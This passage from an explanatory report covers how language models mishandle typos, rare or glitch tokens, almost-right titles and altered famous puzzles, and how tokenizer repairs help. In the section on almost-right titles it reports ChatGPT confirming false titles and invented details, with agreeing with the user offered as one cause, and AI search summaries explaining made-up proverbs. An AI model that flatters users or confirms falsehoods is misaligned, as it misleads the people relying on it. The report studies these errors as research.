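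Sun and colleagues measure the benefit by the loss from errors, which fell to 0.82 and 0.29 points. Their figures imply that the new cut also lowered scores on undamaged questions by about half a point, which makes the remaining loss look smaller and the benefit larger. These models learned from text with the old cuts, so a model trained without the residues might gain more.

Merge residues also appear in text without errors, where they seem to do little harm. With Llama 3.1 8B, 74% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K contained at least one. The model solved 84.5% of the problems, compared with 84.4% when the problems were split into tokens without residues.

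One reason may be that R measures a token's relative frequency, not how many examples the model has seen. Suppose a piece occurs a million times in the training text and all but 10,000 instances become part of longer tokens. Its R is 0.01, but the model still has 10,000 examples to learn from. If a piece with the same R occurs only 1,000 times, the model has just 10. Both have an R low enough to count as "merge residue", but only the second is likely to cause serious trouble.

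The informal tests in *SmartyHeaderCode* also suggest that word endings are a mild problem. GPT-4 almost always repeated "innitus" and "ournemouth" correctly, while GPT-3.5 occasionally made mistakes. When asked to spell such an ending letter by letter, both models sometimes spelled the whole word instead, presumably "tinnitus" or "Bournemouth". This report calls that overcorrection, because the user had asked about the shorter string. GPT-4 also had no trouble repeating "blasphournemouth", a string made by joining two awkward pieces.

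### Finding under-trained tokens

A vocabulary may have 200,000 tokens, so testing each with several questions takes a long time. In 2024, Land and Bartolo found a faster method, which uses the embeddings to pick out tokens that a model is likely to handle badly.

Their first method uses the length of the embedding, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Training improves a token's embedding only when the token appears in the text. Many developers also use weight decay, which pulls the model's numbers slightly towards zero at each training step. If a token never appears, its embedding either shrinks towards zero or stays close to its starting value, which is usually small. An unusually short embedding therefore suggests that the token rarely appeared in training.

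This is harder in models that use the same table of embeddings for reading and writing. When a model writes, it scores every token in the vocabulary, and training lowers the scores of the wrong ones. Tokens that never appear in the training text are always wrong, so their embeddings all get pushed in much the same direction.

Land and Bartolo's second method uses this shared direction. They take tokens that they know to be unused, average their embeddings in the output table, and measure how far every other token is from this average:

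distance = 1 − cosine similarity

A small distance means that the token's embedding resembles those of the unused tokens.

Both methods rank tokens without a natural cut-off, so Land and Bartolo tested the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary by prompting the model to repeat each token. They confirmed a token as under-trained only if the model gave it a probability below 1% with every prompt. Normal tokens get a high probability in this test.

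The shortcut of testing only the tokens with the most suspicious embeddings was checked on OLMo, whose training text is public. Those embeddings did belong to the tokens that appeared least often in training. Testing all 49,575 eligible tokens confirmed 191 as under-trained. Testing only the 993 most suspicious confirmed 175, about nine in ten of that total, with a fiftieth as many tests.

Across the models in the study, severely under-trained tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. Chizhov and colleagues used the same software in 2026 to examine three models for code. In Qwen2.5 Coder, 93% of the most suspicious tokens were words or characters in non-Latin scripts, and only 2% were ordinary words or parts of words in the Latin alphabet. Someone typing in English would rarely produce most of these tokens, even with typos.

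#### OpenAI's models

OpenAI doesn't publish the embeddings of the models behind ChatGPT, so Land and Bartolo took a list of suspect tokens from open models with a related vocabulary and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to repeat them. Some wrong answers turned into endless repetition. In other cases, the model couldn't distinguish its wrong answer from what the researchers had typed.

In 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, whose embeddings anyone can download. Its vocabulary has 201,088 tokens, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card. In *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, Lennart Finke found that about 936 of these tokens, or 0.5%, have very short embeddings.

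That share is in line with Land and Bartolo's range, but it may be a poor guide to ordinary text. The vocabulary has 1,090 tokens beyond the 199,998 regular ones in o200k_base. These are special tokens, and OpenAI may have reserved many of them but never used them. They could account for nearly all of the short embeddings.

A reader of Finke's article also cautioned that several factors influence an embedding's length. For example, the method partly relies on weight decay, which developers don't always apply to embeddings. The first version of OLMo had no weight decay, so Land and Bartolo had to use the output table instead.

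### Why one study finds so many more

Tang and colleagues report far higher numbers in their October 2026 study, counting 22,026 glitch tokens in Llama 3.1 8B, or 17.2% of its vocabulary. They asked the model to repeat each token, spell it character by character, and count its characters. If the model failed even one of these tasks, they counted the token as a glitch token.

Tang and colleagues' definition of a glitch token counts failures on three tasks, two of which are hard for reasons that have little to do with rare tokens. A token's embedding doesn't list its letters, so a model can represent a word's meaning well and still miscount its letters. In *SmartyHeaderCode*, for example, the models could generally repeat the programming terms "edTextBox" and "legalArgumentException" but sometimes misspelled them. Those misspellings would make both terms glitch tokens under Tang and colleagues'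 definition, although both would pass Land and Bartolo's repetition test.

An appendix to Tang and colleagues' paper shows how the total for Llama 3.1 8B grows with each task:

| Definition of a glitch token | Tokens | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Fails repetition | 11,733 | 9.1% |
| Fails repetition or spelling | 16,579 | 12.9% |
| Fails repetition, spelling or length | 22,026 | 17.2% |

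Almost half of the glitch tokens pass the repetition test, and a quarter fail only the length test, which requires counting characters. Tang and colleagues argue that the counting failures aren't just signs of a general weakness at counting, since at least 80% of the tokens in every vocabulary pass the length test. But long or unusual strings are probably harder to count than short words, so a general weakness could also cause failures on some tokens and not others.

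Even the 9.1% of tokens that fail repetition is about 20 times the share that Land and Bartolo found in the similar Llama 3 8B, where they confirmed 556 tokens, or 0.4%. They tested only the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary, so they could not have found 9%. But their results for OLMo suggest that they missed few tokens meeting their definition because of this limit, so most of the gap must come from the definition.

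Tang and colleagues failed a token if even one answer did not match it exactly. If a model gives the right token a probability of 40% and a slightly different version 45%, it will write the wrong version and the token will fail. The same token would pass Land and Bartolo's test, which required a probability of only 1%. Land and Bartolo also left out tokens that contain only part of a character's code, which a model can hardly be expected to repeat in a chat, while Tang and colleagues kept them.

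The number of glitch tokens also depends on the model's ability. Llama 3.1 70B has the same vocabulary as the 8B version but 28% fewer glitch tokens by the broad definition (15,878). The count therefore measures how well a particular model handles its tokens rather than how many of them are faulty.

The broad definition does include some tokens that cause trouble in use, such as "fortawesome", a name from software. In Tang and colleagues' example, a model given this token described a game about building forts, but it correctly described a library of icons when the user put a space between "fort" and "awesome".

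They also tested 2,000 glitch tokens in each of five models on more practical tasks: answering questions about a name, copying text exactly and completing names in code. Average accuracy was 45.2%, and it rose to 67.8% when they split the same strings into different tokens, so the original tokens caused a good part of the errors. The paper doesn't give the accuracy for normal tokens on these tasks, so it's unclear how much of the remaining difficulty is specific to these strings.

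## Almost-right titles, names, sayings and puzzles

Every word in the title *The Old Man and the Lake* is common, so rare tokens can't explain a wrong answer about it. A model might answer about *The Old Man and the Sea* without mentioning the difference (silent substitution), confirm that the altered title exists (false confirmation), or make up a plot or publication date for it (invention). Silent substitution does little harm if the user misremembered the title, but false confirmation and invention would mislead even that user.

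### Mammoths, purple dogs and two Harrison Fords

In 2025, a ChatGPT user tried a series of odd questions after reading about a mistake it made. When people asked ChatGPT to say in one word whether any mammoths were still alive in December, it often answered "Yes", although most people would take the question to mean last December.

The tester asked whether Albert Camus had written a story whose title is translated as "The Strangest". ChatGPT said yes and added that translators often call it "The Strangest" or "The Stranger". Camus did write *The Stranger*, but translators don't use the title "The Strangest", so ChatGPT confirmed something false. Once, ChatGPT invented a short story called *Le Plus Strang*, which isn't correct French.

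Another question offered two wrong titles for Anton Chekhov's story "The Lady with the Dog". The tester asked whether its usual English title was "The Lady with the Purple Dog" or "The Lady with the Mauve Dog". ChatGPT chose purple, calling it the standard title and explaining that it sounds more natural in English. When the tester asked more openly whether it was a mistake to think that serious publishers used "Purple Dog", ChatGPT gave the real title but still claimed that some translators preferred the purple version.

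Two film actors have been called Harrison Ford. The earlier one worked in silent films and made only one sound film, in 1932. When the tester asked about the films of the Harrison Ford who was "not the Star Wars one", ChatGPT listed *Raiders of the Lost Ark* and other films starring the Star Wars actor.

These are individual answers, mostly without a count of how often each occurred, and it isn't certain which model gave them. The tester attributed most of them to GPT-4, but ChatGPT was using both GPT-4 and GPT-5 at the time. The tester's only check was to ask ChatGPT which model it was. The tester didn't do this every time, and a model can be wrong about its own name.

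### Three explanations

The tester suggested that ChatGPT tends to agree with what the user seems to believe, to defend what it has already written, and to favour what is most common in its training text. Each explanation fits some of the examples but not others.

Agreeing with the user would explain ChatGPT's answers about Camus and Chekhov, and why it named a third child of Francis Bacon, who had no children. But an agreeable model should have accepted that the user didn't mean the Star Wars actor. The mammoth question also contains no belief to agree with, and ChatGPT correctly answered "No" when the tester asked it about nine other extinct creatures.

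ChatGPT may defend its own words because a language model writes one token at a time and can't go back to delete any, so a bad opening limits what can follow. The tester asked whether it was false both that the Earth revolves around the Sun and that chameleons are mammals. ChatGPT began with "Both statements are false" and then justified this by saying that the Earth *orbits* the Sun.

A question about birds came closest to a controlled test of this idea. The tester asked whether "Black-capped" range more over Korea or China, leaving out the bird's name. Black-capped kingfishers live in both countries, while black-capped chickadees live in North America. When ChatGPT began by saying that the name was ambiguous, it always went on to answer correctly. When it began with "Black-capped Chickadees", it often placed the chickadees in Asia. Telling it not to echo the question made it answer correctly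 every time. But this can't be how the mammoth error started, because that answer was only one word long and there were no earlier words in it to stay consistent with.

Common text better explains ChatGPT's answer about mammoths. Scientists discovered that mammoths had survived on Wrangel Island, off Siberia, for thousands of years after they were thought to have died out, and many news articles reported that they were "still alive" when the Egyptians built the pyramids. The tester reasoned that these articles had made "Yes" more likely. When the question was about *mainland* mammoths, ChatGPT answered "No", as this explanation predicts.

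Questions about flags gave a similar result. The tester needed a certain number of stars for an art project and asked whether an American flag would have that many to cut out. The current flag has 50, so the answer should be yes for any smaller number. ChatGPT said "No" to 12 and 14 but "Yes" to 13, the number on the first flag. It also said "No" to 15 and 48, which appeared on later, less famous flags.

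But how common a text is doesn't explain why ChatGPT accepted "The Strangest" or the purple dog, since the real titles are far more common. It better explains why a model silently substitutes the real title than why it confirms a wrong one. With three explanations to choose from, it's also easy to find one that fits almost any error after the fact.

The tester tried to produce an error. ChatGPT chose Ceres when asked which of five gods an ancient Roman should turn to for help with fertility and motherhood. When the question followed an introduction about NASA's missions to the planet Venus, it chose Venus every time. This shows that irrelevant context can change an answer, but it is little evidence about common text, because the training text was the same in both cases. Venus isn't clearly wrong either, as the Romans also worshipped her as a mother.

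#### Not knowing the answer

None of the tester's explanations mentions that ChatGPT may not have known how many silent films Ford appeared in. It probably didn't, since its answers ranged from 2 to 80 even when the question specified "the silent film actor".

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) propose a way to tell whether a model lacks knowledge or fails to use it. When a model gives a confident wrong answer, they rephrase the question in about ten other ways, without adding hints. If the model answers at least one version correctly, they treat the knowledge as accessible. If it answers none correctly and never expresses doubt, they call the error a confabulation.

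Camus's title would almost certainly pass this test, since ChatGPT gave the correct translation in the same sentence as the wrong one. The Ford question is harder to classify. "The silent film actor" gives the model more information than "not the Star Wars one", so it is a hint and wouldn't count.

The test also works badly for yes-or-no questions. A model that guessed at random on ten versions of a question would get at least one right 99.9% of the time, and so would appear to know the answer.

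### When the right answer is an unlikely text

There is controlled evidence from 2023 that how common a text is affects a model's answers even when it shouldn't. Besides the word-reversal test described earlier, McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-4 sentences in a cipher that replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. Decoding only requires counting back, so how likely the hidden sentence is shouldn't matter. But GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely sentences and 13% of the unlikely ones.

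How common the task was also mattered. A cipher that shifts letters by 13 is over 100 times more common on the internet than one that shifts them by 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded a message shifted by 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning". It decoded a message shifted by 12 as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", which is fluent English but has almost nothing to do with the letters it received.

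Likely text in the question also helped, though less. GPT-4 correctly put 21% of likely sentences into the cipher, compared with 11% of unlikely ones.

McCoy and colleagues considered only the effects of pretraining, not the later phase that turns a model into a chat assistant, so their results can't show whether that phase makes the model too agreeable. The results do suggest what may happen with an altered puzzle. The training text may contain many copies of the original, each followed by the original answer. If someone changes one number, most of the puzzle still matches those copies, and the old answer remains a likely continuation.

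### Invented and altered sayings

In April 2025, people noticed that Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, would explain proverbs that the searcher had made up. The best-known example was "You can't lick a badger twice", which the summary explained as meaning that you can't fool the same person twice. These reports are anecdotes, with no count of how many invented proverbs the summaries rejected.

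A model makes the error of false confirmation when it presents a made-up proverb as an existing saying. Explaining the proverb isn't necessarily a mistake, since a person who heard the badger proverb might well guess the same meaning.

*FFE-Hallu* (2026) tests this more systematically, using Persian idioms and proverbs. Some of its fakes change a single word, such as replacing the moon with the sun in "The moon won't stay behind the clouds." Others reverse the meaning of a real proverb, such as "a wise enemy is better than a foolish friend." A third group consists of new phrases, written by GPT-4o, that only sound like Persian proverbs.

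These changes call for different responses. Silently restoring the moon hardly changes the message, but restoring the wise enemy replaces what the user wrote with its opposite. The newly written phrases have no original, so any account of their history would be made up.

Words that sound alike seem to do little harm by themselves. In the English and Japanese tests described earlier, they lowered accuracy by no more than about two points. But those questions contained plenty of other clues to the intended word, whereas a misheard title may be the only clue a user provides.

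### Mistakes that people miss

People also overlook altered wording. When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?", many people answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this a semantic illusion.

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, a paper they later extended to ChatGPT and GPT-4, compared people and models on 50 new questions of this kind. One asked which artist designed the Sagrada Família "located in Madrid". Antoni Gaudí did design it, but it is in Barcelona. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if it pointed out the problem:

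| | Pointed out the error | Fell for it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 26% | 64% |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | 18% | 72% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 74% | not given here |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 88% | not given here |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to people. If a model answered "Gaudí", the researchers asked it separately where the church is, and counted it as fooled only if it answered correctly. The human participants got no follow-up question, so some of them may not have known that the church is in Barcelona.

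GPT-3 could often find the errors if prompted to. Its share of correct answers rose from 18% to 54% when the researchers told it to check the question for invalid assumptions.

ChatGPT did much worse in another test from the same period. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* tested the January 2023 version with questions such as which comic strip features Snoopy, the black and white cat (Snoopy is a dog). ChatGPT was supposed to reply "wrong" if it spotted an error, but did so only 13% of the time. When the wrong word was less similar to the right one, such as "mouse" for Snoopy, the rate was 17%. People also notice less similar words more often, but ChatGPT's difference was no longer statistically significant after excluding examples from earlier papers.

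The gap between 13% and 74% is too large to be chance, but the tests used different questions. Hagendorff and colleagues also let the model explain the problem in its own words, so it may have been less likely to reply with a bare "wrong". The two teams may also have tested different versions of GPT-3.5.

People and models may make the same kind of error for different reasons. Zhang, Gibson and Davis (2023), in *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?*, used sentences like "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored". Most people take this to mean that we should never ignore a head injury, but it literally means that we should ignore all of them, however trivial. They compared the probabilities that four early models, including GPT-3, gave to such sentences and to similar ones that people readily reject. No model consistently matched people's judgments or consistently followed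 the literal meaning.

### Famous puzzles with the difficulty removed

Hagendorff and colleagues also rewrote some famous arithmetic trick questions. In one, a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. The camera costs 20 cents, though 40 is the tempting answer. GPT-4 solved about 95% of these problems, compared with 38% for people. The rewritten questions used different objects and numbers but could be solved by the same method, so a model that had learned the method from the originals could reuse it.

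More recent studies do the reverse. They keep most of the wording and change a detail that makes the familiar solution wrong.

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) took 97 well-known puzzles and made each one trivial with as few edits as possible. In one original, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The puzzle is whether they can all end up the same colour.

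The chameleons can't all become the same colour. Each meeting changes the difference between the numbers of any two colours by 0 or 3. To finish with a single colour, the numbers of the other two must both reach zero, so the difference between them must start as a multiple of 3. Here the differences are 2, 2 and 4. In the easy version there are 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one and all 30 will turn maroon.

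For 64 of the puzzles, the team also told the easy version as a different story with the same logic. The chameleons, for example, became football fans who switch teams. If a model can solve the new story but not the easy version about chameleons, the familiar wording is probably to blame. These are some of the results, in percent correct:

| Model | Original (97) | Easy (97) | Original (64) | Easy (64) | Easy, new story (64) |
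|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 48.5 | 67 | 55 | 63 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.6 | 59.8 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 59.8 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 62.9 | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o3 | 87.6 | 74.2 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro got 6 of the 97 original puzzles wrong, but 18 of the 64 in a subset of them, so the scores for the two sets can't come from the same marked answers. The difference may come from the marking, since people marked the full set and the subset consists of puzzles that a program can mark. It's safer to compare scores within each set.

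All nine models tested on the smaller set did better with the new story than with the familiar wording. o3 solved only about three more puzzles, which could easily be chance, but GPT-4o solved about 12 more. That is good evidence that the familiar wording lowers scores. But GPT-4o still failed almost half of the easy puzzles when the story was new, so the wording doesn't explain all of its failures.

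Malek and colleagues also found leftovers from the original solutions in 76 of GPT-4o's 97 answers to the easy versions and in 38 of o1's. Of these answers, 31 from GPT-4o and 22 from o1 repeated practically the entire original solution and got the puzzle wrong. Correct answers could contain leftovers too. For the easy chameleon puzzle, o1 went through the argument about multiples of 3, found that it no longer ruled anything out, and answered "yes" without mentioning that the purple and yellow chameleons could pair up.

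#### A second set of puzzles

*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) presents 149 new variants of 25 classic puzzles. OpenAI's o3 solved 59.7% of the variants, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%. The paper describes accuracy on the original puzzles as near-perfect but doesn't give the scores, so the size of the drop is unknown.

Of the two OpenAI models, o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o missed, and GPT-4o solved 3 that o3 missed. The researchers attribute the difference to o3's step-by-step reasoning, which is plausible, but the models also differ in other ways.

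Some of the variants are harder than the researchers suggest. In a classic riddle, a dog crosses a river without a bridge and stays dry because the river is frozen. In one variant, the day is hot, it is raining heavily, and the dog crosses without getting any fur wet. The intended answer seems to be that the dog has no fur, which a person could easily miss too.

### Riddles without a trick

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with people. They removed the trick from each of 30 riddles. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The solution is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to solve.

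Nine models answered every riddle ten times, and 100 people each answered six riddles. The researchers also gave the models the first 40% of each original and asked them to continue it word for word, to see which riddles they had memorised:

| | Originals correct | Altered correct | Originals recalled almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
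| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Average of all nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% | |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | |

People found the altered riddles easier than the originals, but every model did worse on them. About nine in ten of the models' errors on the altered riddles came from treating them as trick questions. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version.

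But a model that remembers the original riddle can still solve the altered one. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled the same share of the originals, yet Gemini solved 86% of the altered riddles and Claude 35%. Gemini may have had an advantage if its reasoning mode was on. Fascendini and colleagues say that no model used a reasoning mode, but they report switching it off only for Qwen3.5 and left the other models on their default settings.

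The small number of riddles also makes the scores imprecise. If a model mostly gives the same answer to the same riddle, a score near 45% has a standard error of about 9 points. The difference between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 is therefore not meaningful, but the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest is large enough to take seriously.

A few of the expected answers are debatable. In one altered riddle, two fathers and two sons catch four fish, enough for one each, and the expected explanation is that there are four people. The original riddle's solution, a grandfather, a father and a son, still works, with one fish left over, but the answer key doesn't accept it. The expected answer to another question, when Christmas ends, is December 25, though many Christians would say January 5 or 6.

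### Could the familiar answer be a reasonable guess?

Fascendini and colleagues consider an objection to their conclusion: it is reasonable for a model to look for a trick in a question that sounds like a riddle, because such questions nearly always have one. They reply that the model still fails to check whether the particular question needs a trick.

The objection is partly right. Few people ask what you call a fly with wings unless they are joking or have misremembered the riddle about a fly without wings (a walk). Under the noisy-channel formula, a slip is more plausible when the original is famous. Hagendorff and colleagues similarly ask whether a chatbot should always correct small mistakes, since people often let them pass to keep a conversation going.

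However, a reasonable guess about what someone meant should depend on how likely the slip is. Someone could easily type 15 for 13 in the chameleon puzzle. A person who meant "has keys but can't open locks" is much less likely to write "has keys and can open locks". If models account for this, they should give the original puzzle's answer more often after the first kind of change than after the second. The puzzle studies don't report this comparison, but researchers could make it with the existing questions.

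A model should also drop a reasonable guess when the user rules it out. ChatGPT answered about the Star Wars actor even though the Harrison Ford question explicitly ruled him out. This is only one example from an older model, but it would be easy to run the same test on a larger scale by adding "the wording is intentional" to altered puzzles.

Agreeableness can't explain much of the trouble with puzzles, because someone who asks about chameleons isn't expressing an opinion. It may well explain the Camus and Chekhov answers, but the two Chekhov questions can't test this because both favoured the purple dog. A better test would be to ask about "The Strangest" twice, once as a user who believes the title is right and once as a user who doubts it. If ChatGPT confirmed the title only to the believer, agreeableness would be the likely cause.

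The best-supported explanation for the puzzle results is that models tie a solution too closely to the wording they learned it with. They often have the skill the altered version requires, as the football fans show, but the familiar text leads them to use the old solution. The results for o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro suggest that a model can know the famous version well and still notice when it doesn't apply.

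## Repairs to the input, the tokenizer and the training

A typo can be corrected in the text before the tokenizer splits it. Repairs at later stages change how the tokenizer splits the text, how the model is trained or which units it reads. Almost all of this work deals with typos and rare tokens, not with almost-right titles and puzzles.

### Correcting the question first

A blog post, *Active typo correction outperforms passive typo correction in GPT-3.5*, tested the simplest repair, correcting the spelling before answering, on an early ChatGPT model. The author took common-sense questions that GPT-3.5 had answered correctly and put typos of varying severity into the key word of each. The model got 88.8% of 2,458 misspelled questions right. When the author first asked it to correct the spelling and then gave it the corrected question in a new prompt, it got 92.0% right.

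Correction helped most when the typo was mild or the word was easy to guess from the rest of the sentence. It sometimes made the answers worse when the typos were hardest. The author suggests that GPT-3.5 mostly ignored a string that looked like nonsense, whereas a spelling corrector has to replace it with something, and the wrong word can change the question.

The 92.0% also doesn't count any harm the correction does to questions without typos. The random procedure left some words unchanged, and GPT-3.5 tried to correct some of those too, but the author removed them from the test. Such harm matters because a chat service would have to run the correction on every question. If one question in ten contains a typo, a gain of 3.2 points on those questions raises overall accuracy by only 0.32 points. That gain would disappear if the correction turned a right answer into a wrong one for one in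 280 of the questions without typos.

Zhu and colleagues tried several repairs on Llama 3.1 8B in 2026, using 100 questions per test. They report what share of the lost accuracy each repair recovered. Converted back to percentages of right answers, the results are:

| | BoolQ, keyboard noise | BoolQ, swaps | GSM8K, keyboard noise | GSM8K, swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean question | 83 | 83 | 81 | 81 |
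| Typos left alone | 73 | 73 | 65 | 67 |
| Spelling checker | 76 | 72 | 67 | 63 |
| Warning that the text has typos | 58 | 65 | 61 | 60 |
| Model rewrites the text first | 13 | 11 | 73 | 67 |

The spelling checker's effects are too small to distinguish from chance. The warning lowered accuracy in all four tests, so it probably did some harm.

Letting the model rewrite the text recovered half of the loss that keyboard noise caused in mathematics, but reduced the score on BoolQ, a reading task, to 13%. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the model rewriting parts of the passage that the question depended on, but that can't fully explain such a low score. BoolQ has only yes-or-no questions, so a model that couldn't read the passage would still get about half right by guessing. The score suggests that many of the replies weren't a yes or a no, perhaps because the rewriting had removed the question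 or the instruction to answer it. If so, a more careful prompt might avoid most of the damage.

In a separate test, the much larger Llama 3.3 70B did the rewriting. This raised the BoolQ score with keyboard noise from 72% to 80%, about the same as on clean text, but changed none of the other three scores. A tokenizer always cuts the same text in the same way, so a question with every letter restored would produce the original tokens. This contradicts Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that correcting the spelling doesn't restore the tokens the model needs. The larger model must have left some errors in place or introduced new ones. The paper doesn't report how many words that model restored, which would show how often each happened.

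### Why a wrong correction can be worse than a typo

Zhu and colleagues also built a repair program that looks for suspicious words and replaces each with the most common dictionary word within two edits. It was good at finding typos but restored the right word only 67% to 70% of the time. In tests with four models on two tasks, the program never clearly improved accuracy, and it clearly lowered accuracy once.

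The program corrects a word based on spelling and word frequency and ignores the rest of the sentence, so its P(meant) in the noisy-channel formula is the same in every context. It would correct "whay" the same way in a sentence about penguins as in one about grammar.

Even a better corrector can do harm, because the model that answers receives only the corrected text. Someone who reads "A penguin is not a whay" can consider both "what" and "whale". If a corrector changes the word to "whale", the sentence becomes fluent and true, with no sign that the user may have meant something else. A separate correction step can only remove information about the typing, so it helps only when the corrector is better at interpreting typos than the model that answers. Developers could avoid this loss by passing on both versions, or by correcting a word only when the corrector is confident, as the GPT-3.5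 post suggests.

Numbers are harder to repair. If someone swaps two digits and turns 15 loaves into 51, a spelling checker finds nothing to correct. The formula also favours keeping 51. Someone who means 51 types "51" nearly every time, while someone who means 15 might type "51" once in a thousand times. If the two numbers were equally plausible beforehand, 51 is about a thousand times likelier to be what the person meant, so the model should answer for 51 loaves.

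The rest of the problem sometimes shows that a number is wrong. If the baker had only 20 loaves to sell, 51 is impossible, and the model could point this out. But there may be several ways to correct the mistake.

### Telling the model to expect typos

Prompting the model to look for the intended meaning avoids a separate correction step. Lee and Lee tested such a prompt on their Korean exam questions. They warned the model that the question might contain typos, and asked it to infer the intended meaning and reply with only the letter of the answer.

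The effect of warning models about typos ranged from a loss of 1.1 points on misspelled questions to a gain of 1.2, depending on the model and the kind of typo. A.X-Light gained the most, but it gained slightly more on clean questions, so the warning wasn't specifically helping it read typos. In a mathematics test, the same kind of warning cut Qwen3-4B's score on clean problems from 34.0% to 18.0%. Lee and Lee don't explain this drop, but it shows that even a harmless-looking warning needs testing on clean questions.

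Running the questions through KoGEC, a Korean grammar and spelling corrector, didn't reliably help either. It lowered all four models' accuracy on questions with wrong letters by 0.5 to 1.2 points. In one badly garbled question about accounting information, KoGEC removed the word "accounting" and produced a fluent question about information in general. On mathematics problems, it sometimes returned nothing or repeated itself endlessly, even when the problem had no typos.

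Asking the models to work out the meaning step by step worked better. One question, about which instrument measures length with a precise screw, had a stray letter in the word for "screw". The smaller EXAONE model chose vernier calipers when it had to answer directly. When it could reason first, it pointed out the typo, worked out the intended word and chose the micrometer.

Reasoning raised scores on misspelled questions in all of Lee and Lee's tests, but it usually raised scores on clean questions more. Zhu and colleagues found the same with GPT-4o in mathematics, where reasoning raised its score from 40% to 70% on problems with swap typos and from 42% to 90% on clean ones. A user who makes typos is therefore better off with reasoning, even though it widens the gap between scores on clean and misspelled questions.

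Reasoning also takes longer and costs more. Lee and Lee reduced this overhead by training a simple classifier to recognise typos from the model's hidden states, and letting the model reason only when the classifier detected one. This shortened the output by about 37% on average and kept most of the benefit on misspelled questions. On questions that all the models could answer when spelled correctly, using the classifier to choose which ones to reason about beat choosing the same number at random by up to 2.3 points. The method requires access to the model's hidden states, so only OpenAI could try it on ChatGPT.

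### Changing the tokenizer of a finished model

Some repairs keep the user's spelling and change only how the tokenizer splits it. Sun and colleagues designed LiteToken to remove merge residues without retraining the model.

For example, the tokenizer of the Qwen models splits "corruptions" into " cor" and "ruptions", and "ruptions" is a residue. LiteToken undoes the merges that built "ruptions" until only ordinary tokens are left, which gives " cor", "ru", "ption" and "s". It then reapplies the tokenizer's merges, except those that create residues. The first three pieces now join, so the word still has two tokens, but they are the ordinary tokens " corruption" and "s". In the same way, " democr" and "atically" become " democratic" and "ally".

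As described earlier, this more than halved the smaller Qwen model's loss from typos chosen to produce residues, though part of that improvement came from a lower score on clean questions. The new cut also seems to lower scores slightly on ordinary benchmarks. Sun and colleagues compared it with the old cut on six benchmarks with five models, and it scored lower in 27 of the 30 comparisons, though never by more than about one point. Two were ties, and in the last the score jumps from 39 to 73, which must be a misprint. They describe performance as preserved, which is fair for practical purposes, but so many small losses are unlikely to be chance. Sentences that contained a residue also became 1.5% to 4.5% longer in tokens.

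#### Why deleting merges creates new errors

Tang and colleagues first tried a more direct repair for glitch tokens, deleting the merge rules that create them so that the tokenizer would leave the strings in smaller pieces. In Llama 3.1 8B, this fixed 36.8% of the glitch tokens (about 8,100). But it caused errors in 9.7% of the normal tokens (about 10,300), so the model had more glitch tokens than before.

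The new errors arose because the tokenizer builds longer tokens from shorter ones. In Qwen3.8-27B, "rastructure" is a glitch token, but the tokenizer also needs it to build "Infrastructure". Without the rule for "rastructure", the tokenizer split the common word "Infrastructure" into three pieces, and the model failed the tests on it.

Their method, GlitchPatch, therefore doesn't change the merge rules. The tokenizer cuts the text as usual, and a program then checks the result against a table of known glitch tokens. If "rastructure" appears as a separate token, the program replaces it with other tokens that spell the same letters. "Infrastructure" stays whole because its token isn't in the table. LiteToken also acts after the normal cut, so it avoids the same problem.

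To build the table, GlitchPatch looks for all the ways to spell a glitch token using normal tokens, and tries the most promising ones in 12 test prompts. It scores each new cut like this:

score = fixed / 12 − 2 × broken / passed − 0.02 × added / 8

"Fixed" is the number of prompts that the model failed with the original token but passes with the new cut, and "broken" is the number that it passed before but now fails. "Passed" is the number that it passed originally, and "added" is the number of extra tokens. A cut must score above 0.05 and pass some separate checks.

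Suppose the model passes 4 of the 12 prompts with the original token. A new cut adds two tokens, fixes six failures and breaks one success. Its score is 6/12 − 2 × 1/4 − 0.02 × 2/8, or −0.005, so GlitchPatch rejects it. If it broke nothing, it would score 0.495.

GlitchPatch fixed an average of 85.1% of the glitch tokens across ten models. This rate depended on choosing a separate cut for each token. When Tang and colleagues instead undid the last merge of every glitch token in three models, they fixed only 38% to 44%.

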